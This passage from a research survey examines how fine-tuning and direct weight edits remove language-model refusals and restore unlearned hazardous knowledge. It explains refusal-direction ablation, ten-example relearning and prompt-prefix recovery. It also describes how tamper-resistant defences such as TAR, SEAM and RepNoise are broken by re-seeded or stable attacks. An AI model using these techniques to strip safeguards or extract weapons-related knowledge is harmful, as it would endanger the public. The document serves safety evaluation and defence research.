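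All of this evidence comes from small models that start answering immediately. Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning first, and their decision to refuse may form at any point in it. *gpt-oss* reasons this way and still lost its refusals, so reasoning alone doesn't protect them, but this doesn't show whether its refusals were shallow in the same sense. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still calls the safety training of current models shallow, though it cites the 2024 findings for this. Its own experiment shows that safety training doesn't have to be shallow, since a model trained to assess a request before deciding what to do shows differences throughout the assessment.

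### A single direction in the model's activity

As a model processes text, it represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers, called activations. A property such as sentiment or topic often corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, and the further activations lie along that direction, the more strongly they represent the property. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that corresponds to refusal in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and used the difference between its average activations on the two groups as the direction.

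They then removed that direction from everything the model computed:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

Here x is the activity at some point in the model and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length one. For example, if r is (1, 0) and x is (3, 4), the result is (0, 4). The part along r disappears and the rest stays the same. With the direction removed, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests answered many of them. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

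Someone can build the same subtraction into the weights, so that the model can no longer produce any activity along r. This kind of editing produced the 6,000 altered models in NPR's count. It requires no training and no examples of harmful answers. For each matrix it changes, the edit is a LoRA-type correction with B only one column wide, the smallest that LoRA allows. Since a change this small can disable most refusals, it is less surprising that brief fine-tuning can too.

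The edit worked unevenly on a standard set of 159 harmful requests. Three Qwen models answered 78–84% of them. Llama 2 7B answered 22.6% with Meta's system prompt and 79.9% without it. The larger Llama 2 models showed a similar gap; the 70-billion-parameter version answered 4.4% with the prompt and 62.9% without it. A system prompt can evidently restore many of the refusals the edit removes, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the prompt out.

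Later studies have found that a single direction does not fully account for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including those based on safety, a lack of ability, or an unclear request. The directions differed, but the safety-related ones were closer to one another than to the rest. Removing a direction also left some components of refusal in place. Yet pushing a model along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often it refused, which the paper attributes to a shared core.

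*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises two further findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues identified families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the direction for refusing from the one for recognising that a request is harmful, and showed that a model can stop refusing while it still represents the request as harmful. "One direction" is therefore too simple an account of how refusal works, though it still fairly describes how little an attacker has to change, since the shared core is the part that matters for removal.

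This doesn't prove that fine-tuning removes refusals by suppressing the same direction. Arditi and colleagues showed that a very small change is sufficient, but fine-tuning might make a different one. The two accounts still fit together well, because the team measured activity between the end of the user's request and the start of the reply, where the model has to choose its opening words.

### Few and separable weights

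*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) argues that safety depends on a small share of a model's weights, largely separate from the ones that make it useful. If pruning a few weights (setting them to zero) stops a model from refusing without making it worse at ordinary tasks, then those weights mattered for refusing and little else.

Separability would explain why general ability barely changed in the 2023 experiments. If a model used the same weights to refuse and to reason, removing its refusals should also make it less intelligent, and so less useful for a harmful project. But the steady exam scores fit the single-direction account equally well, so we can't use them to decide between the two.

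The separation isn't complete either. When Hossain and colleagues sought only the highest harm score, one method cut Qwen3-8B's exam score from 59% to 18%. An attacker who trains carelessly can badly damage the model's abilities, and the favourable figures come from configurations selected because they preserved those abilities.

Lermen and colleagues suggest that locating the safety weights may eventually lead to sturdier safeguards. For example, a provider could hold those weights fixed while training a customer's version of the model. This would work only if training had no other way to make the model comply, and there is reason to doubt that. The edit that removes the refusal direction is simple but changes matrices throughout the model, so a small change need not be confined to a few weights. Users of open-weight models could also bypass this safeguard, because they decide which weights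 stay fixed.

### Why ordinary training weakens refusals too

Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly, both benign datasets, made models give more harmful responses. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses rose from about 5% to between 24% and 32%. Hossain and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning also made newer models more harmful, with little loss of ability, but the increase was much smaller than after malicious fine-tuning.

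Qi and colleagues (2023) offer two hypotheses for why fine-tuning removes refusals. One is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier training when later training changes the same weights and includes no examples of the old behaviour. The other is a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Datasets such as Alpaca consist almost entirely of requests followed by answers that comply, so a model trained on them learns to fulfil requests.

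The experiments can't separate the two explanations, because every benign data set in them consisted of instructions with helpful answers. Telling them apart would require training on a different kind of text, where refusals should still weaken if forgetting alone is the cause but mostly survive if the conflict is. Some of the evidence is consistent with forgetting, since larger training steps, which move the weights further, weakened refusals more. The losses were also uneven, with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the first to get through, perhaps because the original safety training had covered them less thoroughly.

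Either process does more harm because refusals are shallow. If a refusal depends on a few opening words, ordinary training that makes a willing opening slightly more likely can lead the model to comply with many requests it used to refuse. Qi and colleagues give the example of a developer who fine-tunes a model as a study aid for teenagers, trusts its original safety training, and never notices that fine-tuning has removed some of it. A provider therefore can't answer the fine-tuning defeater just by showing that its customers are honest.

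In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without telling the user, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations, for example by volunteering malicious advice. This differs from losing refusals because the model may do harm that nobody requested, rather than only complying with harmful requests.

### If the model knows nothing dangerous

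A developer can correctly reply that lost refusals are harmless if the model has no dangerous knowledge to give away, and some experimental evidence supports taking this seriously. Several of the measures in these studies depend more on a model's willingness to answer than on its competence, and a model may answer a forbidden question confidently but wrongly. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues limited how much general ability a model could lose. Without a limit, they obtained models that scored as very harmful but might have been of little practical use. They also found that, after tampering, the chat versions of Llama 3 scored as more harmful than the base versions. The two refused about equally often, so the difference apparently came from the chat versions' better answers.

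But this reply argues from inability rather than from safeguards, so evidence about refusals doesn't support it. Tests of the released model may not support it either. The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on one set of free-response biology questions, but according to Wallace and colleagues this was because it refused to answer, so the score isn't evidence of inability. After they trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it surpassed the human experts' baseline on the same questions. They attribute such gains partly to the missing refusals and partly to new skill, so the difference between the scores isn't a clean measure of the released model's knowledge.

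Attackers can also use fine-tuning to get knowledge from a strong model that they don't have themselves. Zhan and colleagues produced the training answers for GPT-4 with a much weaker model, an altered version of Llama 2. The fine-tuned GPT-4 answered harmful requests as the weaker model did, but it kept its own abilities and scored far above GPT-3.5 on most of the general tests.

The argument that a model knows too little to be dangerous works better for some models than for others. Lermen and colleagues accepted that the models of their day posed limited risks, and the argument was probably a good defence for Llama 2. It has since become harder to make. Hossain and colleagues note that leading developers of closed models have begun to warn that their systems may be crossing thresholds for dangerous capability, and that the best open-weight models are only months behind. A developer who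 still wants to make the argument needs results from a fine-tuned version of the model, as a strict inability argument requires.

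## How fine-tuning brings back unlearned capabilities

If a model has too much knowledge for an inability argument, its developer can try to remove that knowledge and test the model again. Researchers first studied unlearning for privacy, as a way to delete particular people's records without retraining a model from scratch. Unlearning for safety is more ambitious because the developer wants to delete a whole area of knowledge while keeping related areas.

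### The WMDP benchmark

Most tests of whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The questions cover knowledge close to the most dangerous material, such as what someone would need to learn first or one component of a larger project, because publishing questions about the material itself would be risky.

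Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. They don't claim that a model with a high score can help, since it may know many separate facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan. They also hoped that unlearning would make jailbreaks harmless.

### Three ways to unlearn

Unlearning methods usually need two collections of text. The forget set covers the subject to remove, and the retain set covers knowledge the model should keep, such as general biology.

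Gradient ascent is the simplest method. It runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, moving the weights in the direction that makes the error larger:

θ ← θ + η∇L(θ)

The error can grow without limit, so training for too long wrecks the model. A common variant, gradient difference, trains normally on the retain set at the same time to limit the damage.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the process more stable by comparing the model with its original version. For a text x in the forget set, it minimises

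(2/β) log [ 1 + ( p(x; θ) / p(x; θ₀) )^β ]

where θ₀ stands for the original weights and β is a constant that the developer chooses. If r is the ratio of the two probabilities, NPO pushes the probability of x down 2r^β/(1 + r^β) times as hard as gradient ascent does. At the start r is 1 and the two methods push equally hard. With β = 1, once the text has become a hundred times less likely, NPO pushes only about 2% as hard. Training therefore slows down before it destroys the model.

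The third method, which Li and colleagues developed alongside WMDP, is now known as representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It changes the model's internal activity instead of targeting the probabilities of its words. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, write its loss, averaged over the two sets, as

‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h(x) is the model's activations at a chosen layer when it reads x, and h₀(x) is the original model's activations at that layer. The first term pushes activations on the forget set towards c·u, where u is a random direction and c is a constant. The second term keeps activations on the retain set close to h₀(x), and α sets the weight of this term.

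A model can satisfy both parts of the loss without losing any facts, by detecting a hazardous topic and scrambling its activations from that layer onwards. RMU models do tend to produce gibberish when asked about such topics.

### Why a score near 25% proves little

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared unlearning with refusal training on the same subject. It tested Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. It counted whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability as the model's answer, so the model could not get a low score just by declining to answer.

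| Training | Score afterwards | Score after fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | – |
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% |

Refusal training produced the lowest score of the three, although it is meant to change how a model uses its knowledge rather than remove it. Fine-tuning on ten examples restored most of the lost accuracy, so suppression alone can produce a score near chance.

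Łucki and colleagues also recovered knowledge from the RMU model without further training. Subtracting certain directions from its activations, much as Arditi and colleagues did for refusals, raised its score to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. Setting 0.9% of the weights to zero instead raised it to 54.0%. Placing the same text before every question, after optimising that text on six questions, raised it to 53.9%. None of these changes adds knowledge of biology, so the model's weights must have kept most of the answers.

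The last result is a problem even for a chat-only service, since anyone can type a prefix. But finding this prefix required access to the weights, and a better exam score didn't always make the model useful. The prefixes that did best on the exam didn't necessarily restore normal conversation, and with some prefixes that did restore it, the model often gave wrong answers with great confidence.

### Recovery from loosely related text

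Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether fine-tuning on harmless public information would be enough to reverse unlearning. They had GPT write general background paragraphs from public articles on the topics of 15 WMDP questions, and checked that the paragraphs didn't contain the answers to any test question. They fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on this text, then gave these models 70 questions without the answer options and had a language model rate the replies from 1 to 10.

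Another model rated the quality of the replies, and the original model averaged 5.92. In the versions unlearned with LoRA, gradient ascent reduced the average to 1.67, and fine-tuning raised it back to 5.2. NPO reduced it to 1, and fine-tuning raised it to 5.08. These ratings aren't comparable with exam accuracy and don't show that the answers were correct.

RMU resisted fine-tuning better when the model had to complete sentences about the unlearned subject. Hu and colleagues couldn't restore this ability, though they easily restored the model's performance on multiple-choice questions. An evaluator who used only such questions would therefore overstate how much usable help had returned in this case. Fine-tuning was also much more effective when the team knew which layer RMU had altered, which anyone with the original model can find out by comparing the weights.

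Researchers disagree about how closely the training text must relate to the lost knowledge. Łucki and colleagues call their ten examples unrelated, but the examples came from a retain set of general biology, which is close in subject to the forget set. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a small number of examples from the forget set, or relevant to it, fully restored the knowledge in models unlearned by RMU-type methods, while irrelevant examples did not. A provider might therefore hope to screen out relevant training data, but a rule that blocked general biology would also block many honest customers.

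### Tampering as a test method

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made tampering with models part of a standard test. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct, then tried to recover the unlearned biology knowledge with 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and six changed the model's activations or weights.

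To compare the methods before any attack, they computed an unlearning score:

[ (drop in WMDP score) − (drop in general ability) ] / (original WMDP score − 0.25)

A method gets a perfect score of 1 if it reduces WMDP accuracy to chance without reducing general ability. The top-ranked method, representation rerouting, reduced WMDP accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by about 0.01, so it scored (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45, or about 0.96. The table gives the WMDP accuracies for five of the eight methods.

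| Method | Unlearning score | WMDP biology, no attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| TAR, designed to survive fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

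The two methods with nearly perfect unlearning scores lost almost all of their effect under tampering, which prompting alone would not have revealed. Fine-tuning could reverse the leading methods' unlearning within 16 training steps.

TAR resisted best, but its model could barely write fluent text, scoring 0.12 on a conversation test compared with the original model's 0.78. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found a similar pattern in attacks on 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy and a close relative of RMU regained 30, while versions whose general behaviour had already collapsed regained little. Low recovery is therefore evidence for a method only if the model still works.

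Che and colleagues recommend tampering tests even for chat-only models. Fine-tuning attacks generally recovered more unlearned capability than the best prompt attacks, and the success of the two kinds of attack was correlated across models. A developer can therefore fine-tune a private copy to get a cautious estimate of what future prompt attacks might extract. Che and colleagues compare this to designing a building for several times its expected load.

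### Did fine-tuning uncover the knowledge or teach it?

In some of these experiments, evaluators fine-tune a model on papers about a hazardous subject. If its score then rises, the model may have learned the subject from the papers rather than recovered what it knew before unlearning. Counting the training steps doesn't show which happened, because nobody knows how many steps a model without the knowledge would have needed.

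If fine-tuning on a few dangerous facts brings back many others, the model provides uplift that the training data alone would not, which matters for a safety case. Someone who has to supply every dangerous fact gains little from getting the same facts back.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose that a model has learned whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has really removed this fact, nobody should be able to work out the answer from the weights. In symbols,

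I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one tells you about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so researchers estimate it with a split-facts test. They collect facts that can't be guessed from one another and divide them at random into a training set, T, and a test set, V. They unlearn both sets from the model, fine-tune it on T alone, and then ask it about V. Training on T may undo a general tendency to withhold such facts, but it can't teach the model the facts in V.

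An example with invented numbers has 100 unrelated dates, 80 in T and 20 in V, with four options for each date.

| Model | Correct on V before training on T | Correct on V after training on T |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Unlearned | 5 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Never learned the dates | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Before the extra training on T, the unlearned model and the one that never learned the dates look identical, so the score provides almost no evidence, in I. J. Good's sense, about which one is being tested. After the training, the score provides strong evidence, because random guessing would get 14 or more right only about 3 times in 100,000.

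Deeb and Roger summarise the result as a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after training divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. Here it is 14/15, or 93%. The model that never learned the dates would have a rate of 5/15, or 33%, because it would guess some answers correctly. Subtracting the five correct answers expected from guessing from both numbers gives (14 − 5)/(15 − 5), or 90%, which is a fairer measure of how much knowledge came back.

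In the real experiment, T held 628 facts and V held 157. Deeb and Roger tested Llama 3 8B on dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. They applied unlearning with gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, at strengths that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The recovery rate was at least 88% in every case. If the original model scored 65%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 57%, four-fifths of the way from chance back to the original score.

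Fine-tuning still brought back most of the dates even when RMU was applied to them so heavily that accuracy on other material fell to 25%.

The test depends on the facts being independent. To check this, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birthdays, then took a model that had never seen any of them and trained it on T. The model got at most 31.2% on V, so T taught it little or nothing about V. *Beyond Forgetting* provides a different kind of evidence. Its attacks aimed at unlearned biology also recovered knowledge of computer security, which a model could hardly have learned from biology.

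For these methods, fine-tuning mostly uncovers knowledge that is still there. A low recovery rate is weaker evidence that knowledge was removed, because a model that hid each fact separately might keep V hidden even after training on T. Deeb and Roger built a model that hid some birthdays while still giving others, and fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 35% to 83%, but they caution that hiding may work differently in more natural cases. The test also covers only separate facts. A skill such as programming is hard to divide into independent halves, and skills may matter more than facts to someone attempting a difficult project.

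### Why invented biographies are an easier test

When Deeb and Roger taught a model the random birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, the recovery rate was still high for RMU. But it fell below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, not far above the 25% or more that guessing would give. They suspect that fine-tuning adds facts in a superficial way that is easier to reverse, though they tried only one data set of this kind.

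This affects how much weight to give results on TOFU, a popular benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on these biographies and then try to make it unlearn some of them. TOFU's advantage is that they can compare the result with a model that never saw the biographies. But a developer who wants to remove hazardous biology must remove knowledge from the original training, which may be much harder.

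New methods remain vulnerable even on TOFU. *BLADE* (2026) presents a method that a language-model judge rated best of eight on the smallest set of facts to forget, but fine-tuning the model on those facts still weakened the unlearning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that resisted relearning better than gradient ascent and NPO but not as well as retraining without the data. Both tests used the forget set itself for fine-tuning, so they separate hidden knowledge from new learning less cleanly than the split-facts test does.

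### Similar wording as a cause of relearning

Hu and colleagues attribute relearning to learned associations. They taught a model lists of names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", made it unlearn the lists, and then fine-tuned it on passages that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had appeared seven times in each list, the model produced it again in every test after 17 training steps. When the pair had appeared only once, the model never produced it again. Unlearning had made both names unlikely without breaking the link between them, so training on the first name also restored the second.

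Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that similar wording matters more than a shared topic in reviving unlearned knowledge. Earlier work had found that text closer in topic revived more knowledge, but it had also trained on some texts for more steps than others. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues equalised the number of steps and counted the best result at any point in training, most of the advantage disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, meaningless filler text revived about as much knowledge as text about the books.

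Their main experiment used TOFU. They made a Llama 2 model forget ten authors, then tried to recover the authors' full names by fine-tuning it either on other facts about the same ten people or on identically worded questions about other people's full names. When the unlearning had used 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the other facts recovered nothing, while fine-tuning on the questions about other people quickly brought back the ten authors' names.

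The likely reason is that unlearning had suppressed the stock phrase before each name ("The full name of the author is…") more than the name itself. Yoon and colleagues measured the model's error on the phrase and the name separately, and the error on the phrase grew faster. Fine-tuning on other people's names made the model likely to produce the phrase again, and the forgotten name after it. This resembles the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues described, which depend heavily on the opening words of a reply.

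To fix this, they reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning it, so the method could no longer succeed by suppressing one phrase. After 50 unlearning steps on the reworded set, the names did not return under the same attack, and the model kept more of its other knowledge.

TOFU's questions are unusually uniform, which favours both the explanation and the remedy. Scientific papers have no single stock phrase to suppress. On the researchers' similarity scale of 0 to 1, the TOFU texts that revived the names scored 0.45 against the target questions. The three kinds of text used for WMDP all scored between 0.18 and 0.22, so the differences in similarity between them can't explain much. The main experiments also left out RMU. RMU responds more to a text's content than to its phrasing, which may be why *Beyond Forgetting* found that irrelevant examples didn't work.

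### Changes that fine-tuning easily reverses

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines a model's internal activity to explain why fine-tuning brings back unlearned capabilities. Across many texts, this activity varies a lot along a few directions, called dominant components, and only slightly along many others, called minor components. Dominant components carry what the texts have in common. The paper found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components of Llama 3.1 8B, and that fine-tuning often reverses more than 90% of those changes.

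Their simplified theory predicts the share of a change that fine-tuning reverses along component k:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

where σₖ² is the variance of the activity along that component, T the number of fine-tuning steps and c a constant. Suppose that cT is 3. A component with a variance of 1 recovers by 95%, and one with a variance of 0.01 by only 3%. Someone who fine-tunes on related text therefore repairs the dominant components first, and these are where unlearning made most of its changes.

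The proposed fix subtracts the dominant components before computing the unlearning loss, so that training has to change the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues tested it with the split-facts method on both dates and hazardous knowledge. The table shows accuracy on the computer security and biology parts of WMDP. The second and third rows combine MLP Breaking, an existing method, with CIR, an earlier technique that filters dominant components out of the training updates.

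| Method | Security: after unlearning → after fine-tuning | Biology: after unlearning → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% |
| The same, with the new repair | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% |
| RMU with the new repair only | 28.8% → 53.9% | 28.0% → 48.7% |

(The original model scored 57.6% on security and 64.0% on biology.)

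The best combination improved greatly on RMU and barely reduced the model's general exam score (from 65.1% to 64.7% on security), but most of the improvement came from CIR. When added to RMU alone, the new repair lowered the score after fine-tuning by only about one point, less than the theory would suggest. Still, subtracting the dominant components worked better than subtracting middling or random ones, so the choice of components does matter.

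The test may also miss facts that are still in the model. Xiao and colleagues describe minor components as holding information specific to individual examples, so their method might hide each fact separately. Deeb and Roger warned that training on T could fail to reveal V in that case. The low scores show that this kind of fine-tuning no longer works well, but they don't establish that the facts are gone. Xiao and colleagues leave jailbreaks and the compression used to run models on small computers for later work.

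### Spectral updates

Choi and colleagues change how the weights move during unlearning and leave the loss alone. Most training software adjusts each number in a weight matrix separately. A spectral update treats the matrix as a whole. It splits the gradient G into a set of independent directions with strengths,

G = UΣVᵀ

and then moves the weights along UVᵀ, which drops the strengths in Σ. If one direction has a strength of 10 and another 0.1, a plain gradient step moves a hundred times as far along the first, while a spectral step moves equally far along both. This has something in common with the repair by Xiao and colleagues, since both stop a few strong directions from absorbing most of the change.

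Choi and colleagues trained a model to forget a tenth of TOFU, then fine-tuned it on a random tenth of the forgotten data. They measured how short a prompt could be and still draw out the rest of an answer. Spectral updates made the forgotten answers harder to extract whether the unlearning method was gradient difference, NPO or RMU. With NPO, the result stayed close to that of a model that had never seen TOFU's biographies before the same fine-tuning.

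The paper also reports WMDP scores for Zephyr-7B, where spectral updates reduced the biology score after NPO from 51.2% to 40.9% but hardly changed it after RMU (30.8% to 30.3%). It gives no relearning results for WMDP, so its evidence of resistance to fine-tuning comes from tests on invented authors, not hazardous knowledge.

### What a developer can claim after unlearning

If users can fine-tune a model, an inability argument needs to show that nobody can make the model score much higher with little effort. A near-chance score from the released model doesn't show this, because it doesn't cover the versions that users could produce by fine-tuning. Most of the unlearning methods tested so far fail this requirement, since ten examples or 16 training steps were enough to restore much of the lost score.

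These results defeat an inability argument based on low WMDP scores, but they don't prove that the model is dangerous. Recovery gives a model back roughly the capabilities it had before unlearning, and the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in these experiments may never have offered much uplift. WMDP measures knowledge close to hazardous knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack.

Unlearning may still be worthwhile for a chat-only service, because it leaves less knowledge for a jailbreak to extract. In tests by Che and colleagues, the best prompt attack on the RMU model reached 0.34, compared with 0.57 for tampering. A provider that sells fine-tuning could repeat the unlearning after each customer's training. A developer that publishes the weights cannot, so it needs to show that an attacker with a stated amount of resources could not recover the knowledge.

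A developer who claims that fine-tuning can't easily restore unlearned knowledge should report how much data and computing power the evaluators used, whether the data contained the answers, and how many methods they tried. The developer also needs a comparison, because anyone with enough textbooks and computing power can teach a model biology. The natural comparison is a model that never had the knowledge, such as one whose developer filtered it out of the original training data. If restoring the knowledge to the unlearned model takes far less data and computing power than teaching it to the comparison model, the developer has not removed it.

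## Safeguards trained to survive fine-tuning

Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to a model's weights or internal activity. Ordinary refusal training and most unlearning methods provide very little of it, so some researchers now train for it explicitly. If they succeed, the developer of an open-weight model could argue that removing its safeguards takes more resources than the relevant attackers have.

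### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced the best-known method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). TAR starts with a model that already has a safeguard, usually unlearning, and trains it in two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful data for 64 steps. The outer loop measures how harmful the copy has become, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would produce a less harmful model.

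The objective is to find weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over a collection of such attacks. The tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, is small if the attacked model is still safe. The retain loss, L_retain, is small if the unattacked model keeps its ordinary abilities. It combines the usual prediction error on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's activations on that text. The two constants λ set how much each loss counts.

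The choice of L_TR turned out to be important. An obvious option is to reward the model for keeping the attacker's training error high. With that loss, the model learned to make the error shoot up in the first few steps of an attack, after which it quickly fell again. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results for hazardous knowledge by training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about hazardous text. They measured uncertainty by entropy,

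H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

which is largest when every possible next word w is equally likely. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every one of their 64 steps.

TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift, θ′ = θ + δ, because working out exactly how a change in the starting weights would alter the result of 64 training steps is impractical. It then applies to θ whatever change would make θ′ safer. For example, if an attack moves one weight from 2.0 to 2.3 and the attacked model would be safer with a lower value, TAR lowers the starting weight slightly. This approximation ignores that an attack from a different starting point might take a different path.

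The 2024 preprint reports 28 test attacks, and its abstract claims that the safeguards survive thousands of steps of fine-tuning. The conference version by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), which has the same title, claims hundreds of steps. It reports 26 attacks for biology and 24 each for chemistry and computer security. These attacks ran for 500 steps by default. The table shows the conference version's results for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

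| WMDP subject | Undefended model | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attack | RMU, average after attack | Knowledge of other subjects, undefended → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

After the attacks, TAR's average scores stayed much closer to the 25% expected from guessing than RMU's did, but TAR lowered scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It also clearly failed against some attacks. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left the score at 30% or lower, but four raised it to at least 60%, and the most effective raised it to 68%, almost the undefended model's score. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is uneven against some less resource-intensive forms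 of fine-tuning and against settings unlike those used in training.

TAR had weaker results when applied to refusals. Averaged across five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on the defended model, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary model. Before any attack, the defended model scored 6.3 on a conversation test, down from 8.1.

### Self-destructing models

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, present a method called SEAM that lets harmful fine-tuning go ahead but makes it ruin the model. Let g_a be the gradient of the model's error on harmful examples and g_b the gradient of its error on ordinary tasks. A small step of harmful fine-tuning, of size η, changes the error on ordinary tasks by about

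ΔL_b ≈ −η (g_a · g_b)

SEAM trains the model until the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions. Their product is then negative, so each step that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at everything else. The whole loss is

L_ul + α L_up + β cos(g_a, g_b)

where the cosine runs from 1 for gradients in the same direction to −1 for opposite ones. The unlearning part, L_ul, moves the model further from harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage on the way. The part that preserves usefulness, L_up, trains the model to refuse harmful requests. When Wang and colleagues left it out, the model's general ability fell almost to the level of guessing.

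SEAM with all three parts only slightly lowered the general ability of Llama 2 7B, measured as its average score on four tests, from 51.6% to 50.8%. The team then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 harmful examples at various intensities. Weak attacks left it mostly harmless, and the strongest reduced its average score to below 30%, close to guessing on some tests. In another experiment, they trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it with seven others. The strongest attack again destroyed the model's general ability. The weakest produced a harmfulness score of 11.7% and left ability at 49.7%, which narrowly meets the paper's definition of a compromised model (harmfulness above 10% and ability above 30%).

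Wang and colleagues report that the destroyed model was extremely hard to restore, but an attacker can return to the original download and try again with different settings, losing only one training run. Self-destruction is a serious obstacle only if nearly all the settings an attacker might try lead to collapse. Wang and colleagues tested several attacks designed with SEAM in mind, but they left a fuller study of attacks that preserve the model's abilities to later work and did not test SEAM on very large models. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that attacks that preserve the model's abilities have since broken both TAR and SEAM.

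### Repeating the original tests

Independent researchers soon found that the published results depended on details of the tests. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, examined TAR and RepNoise, a defence that trains a model so that its activations on harmful text resemble random noise. They used the models that the original teams had released and mostly kept to the kinds of attack those teams claimed their defences could withstand.

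They first ran three of TAR's own test attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45%. In the new runs, the highest score for each attack was above 60%. The original figures fell within the range of the new ones, so they were accurate, but a single run of each attack could not show how often it would succeed. RepNoise had the same problem.

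If one run succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each fine-tuning run independently has a 30% chance of breaking a safeguard, an attacker who tries five runs has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. An average over runs is a reasonable measure of the risk that an honest user will damage a safeguard by accident, but it understates the risk from an attacker, who can keep the best model.

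Another small change, running the same attacks with widely used training software instead of the original teams' own code, made them more reliable. Neither TAR nor RepNoise had removed what it was meant to remove. TAR's protection seemed to depend on fine-tuning becoming unstable in its first few steps, and when training stayed stable, most of the biology score came back. It also came back after fine-tuning on the retain set, which TAR was supposed to leave alone. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions.

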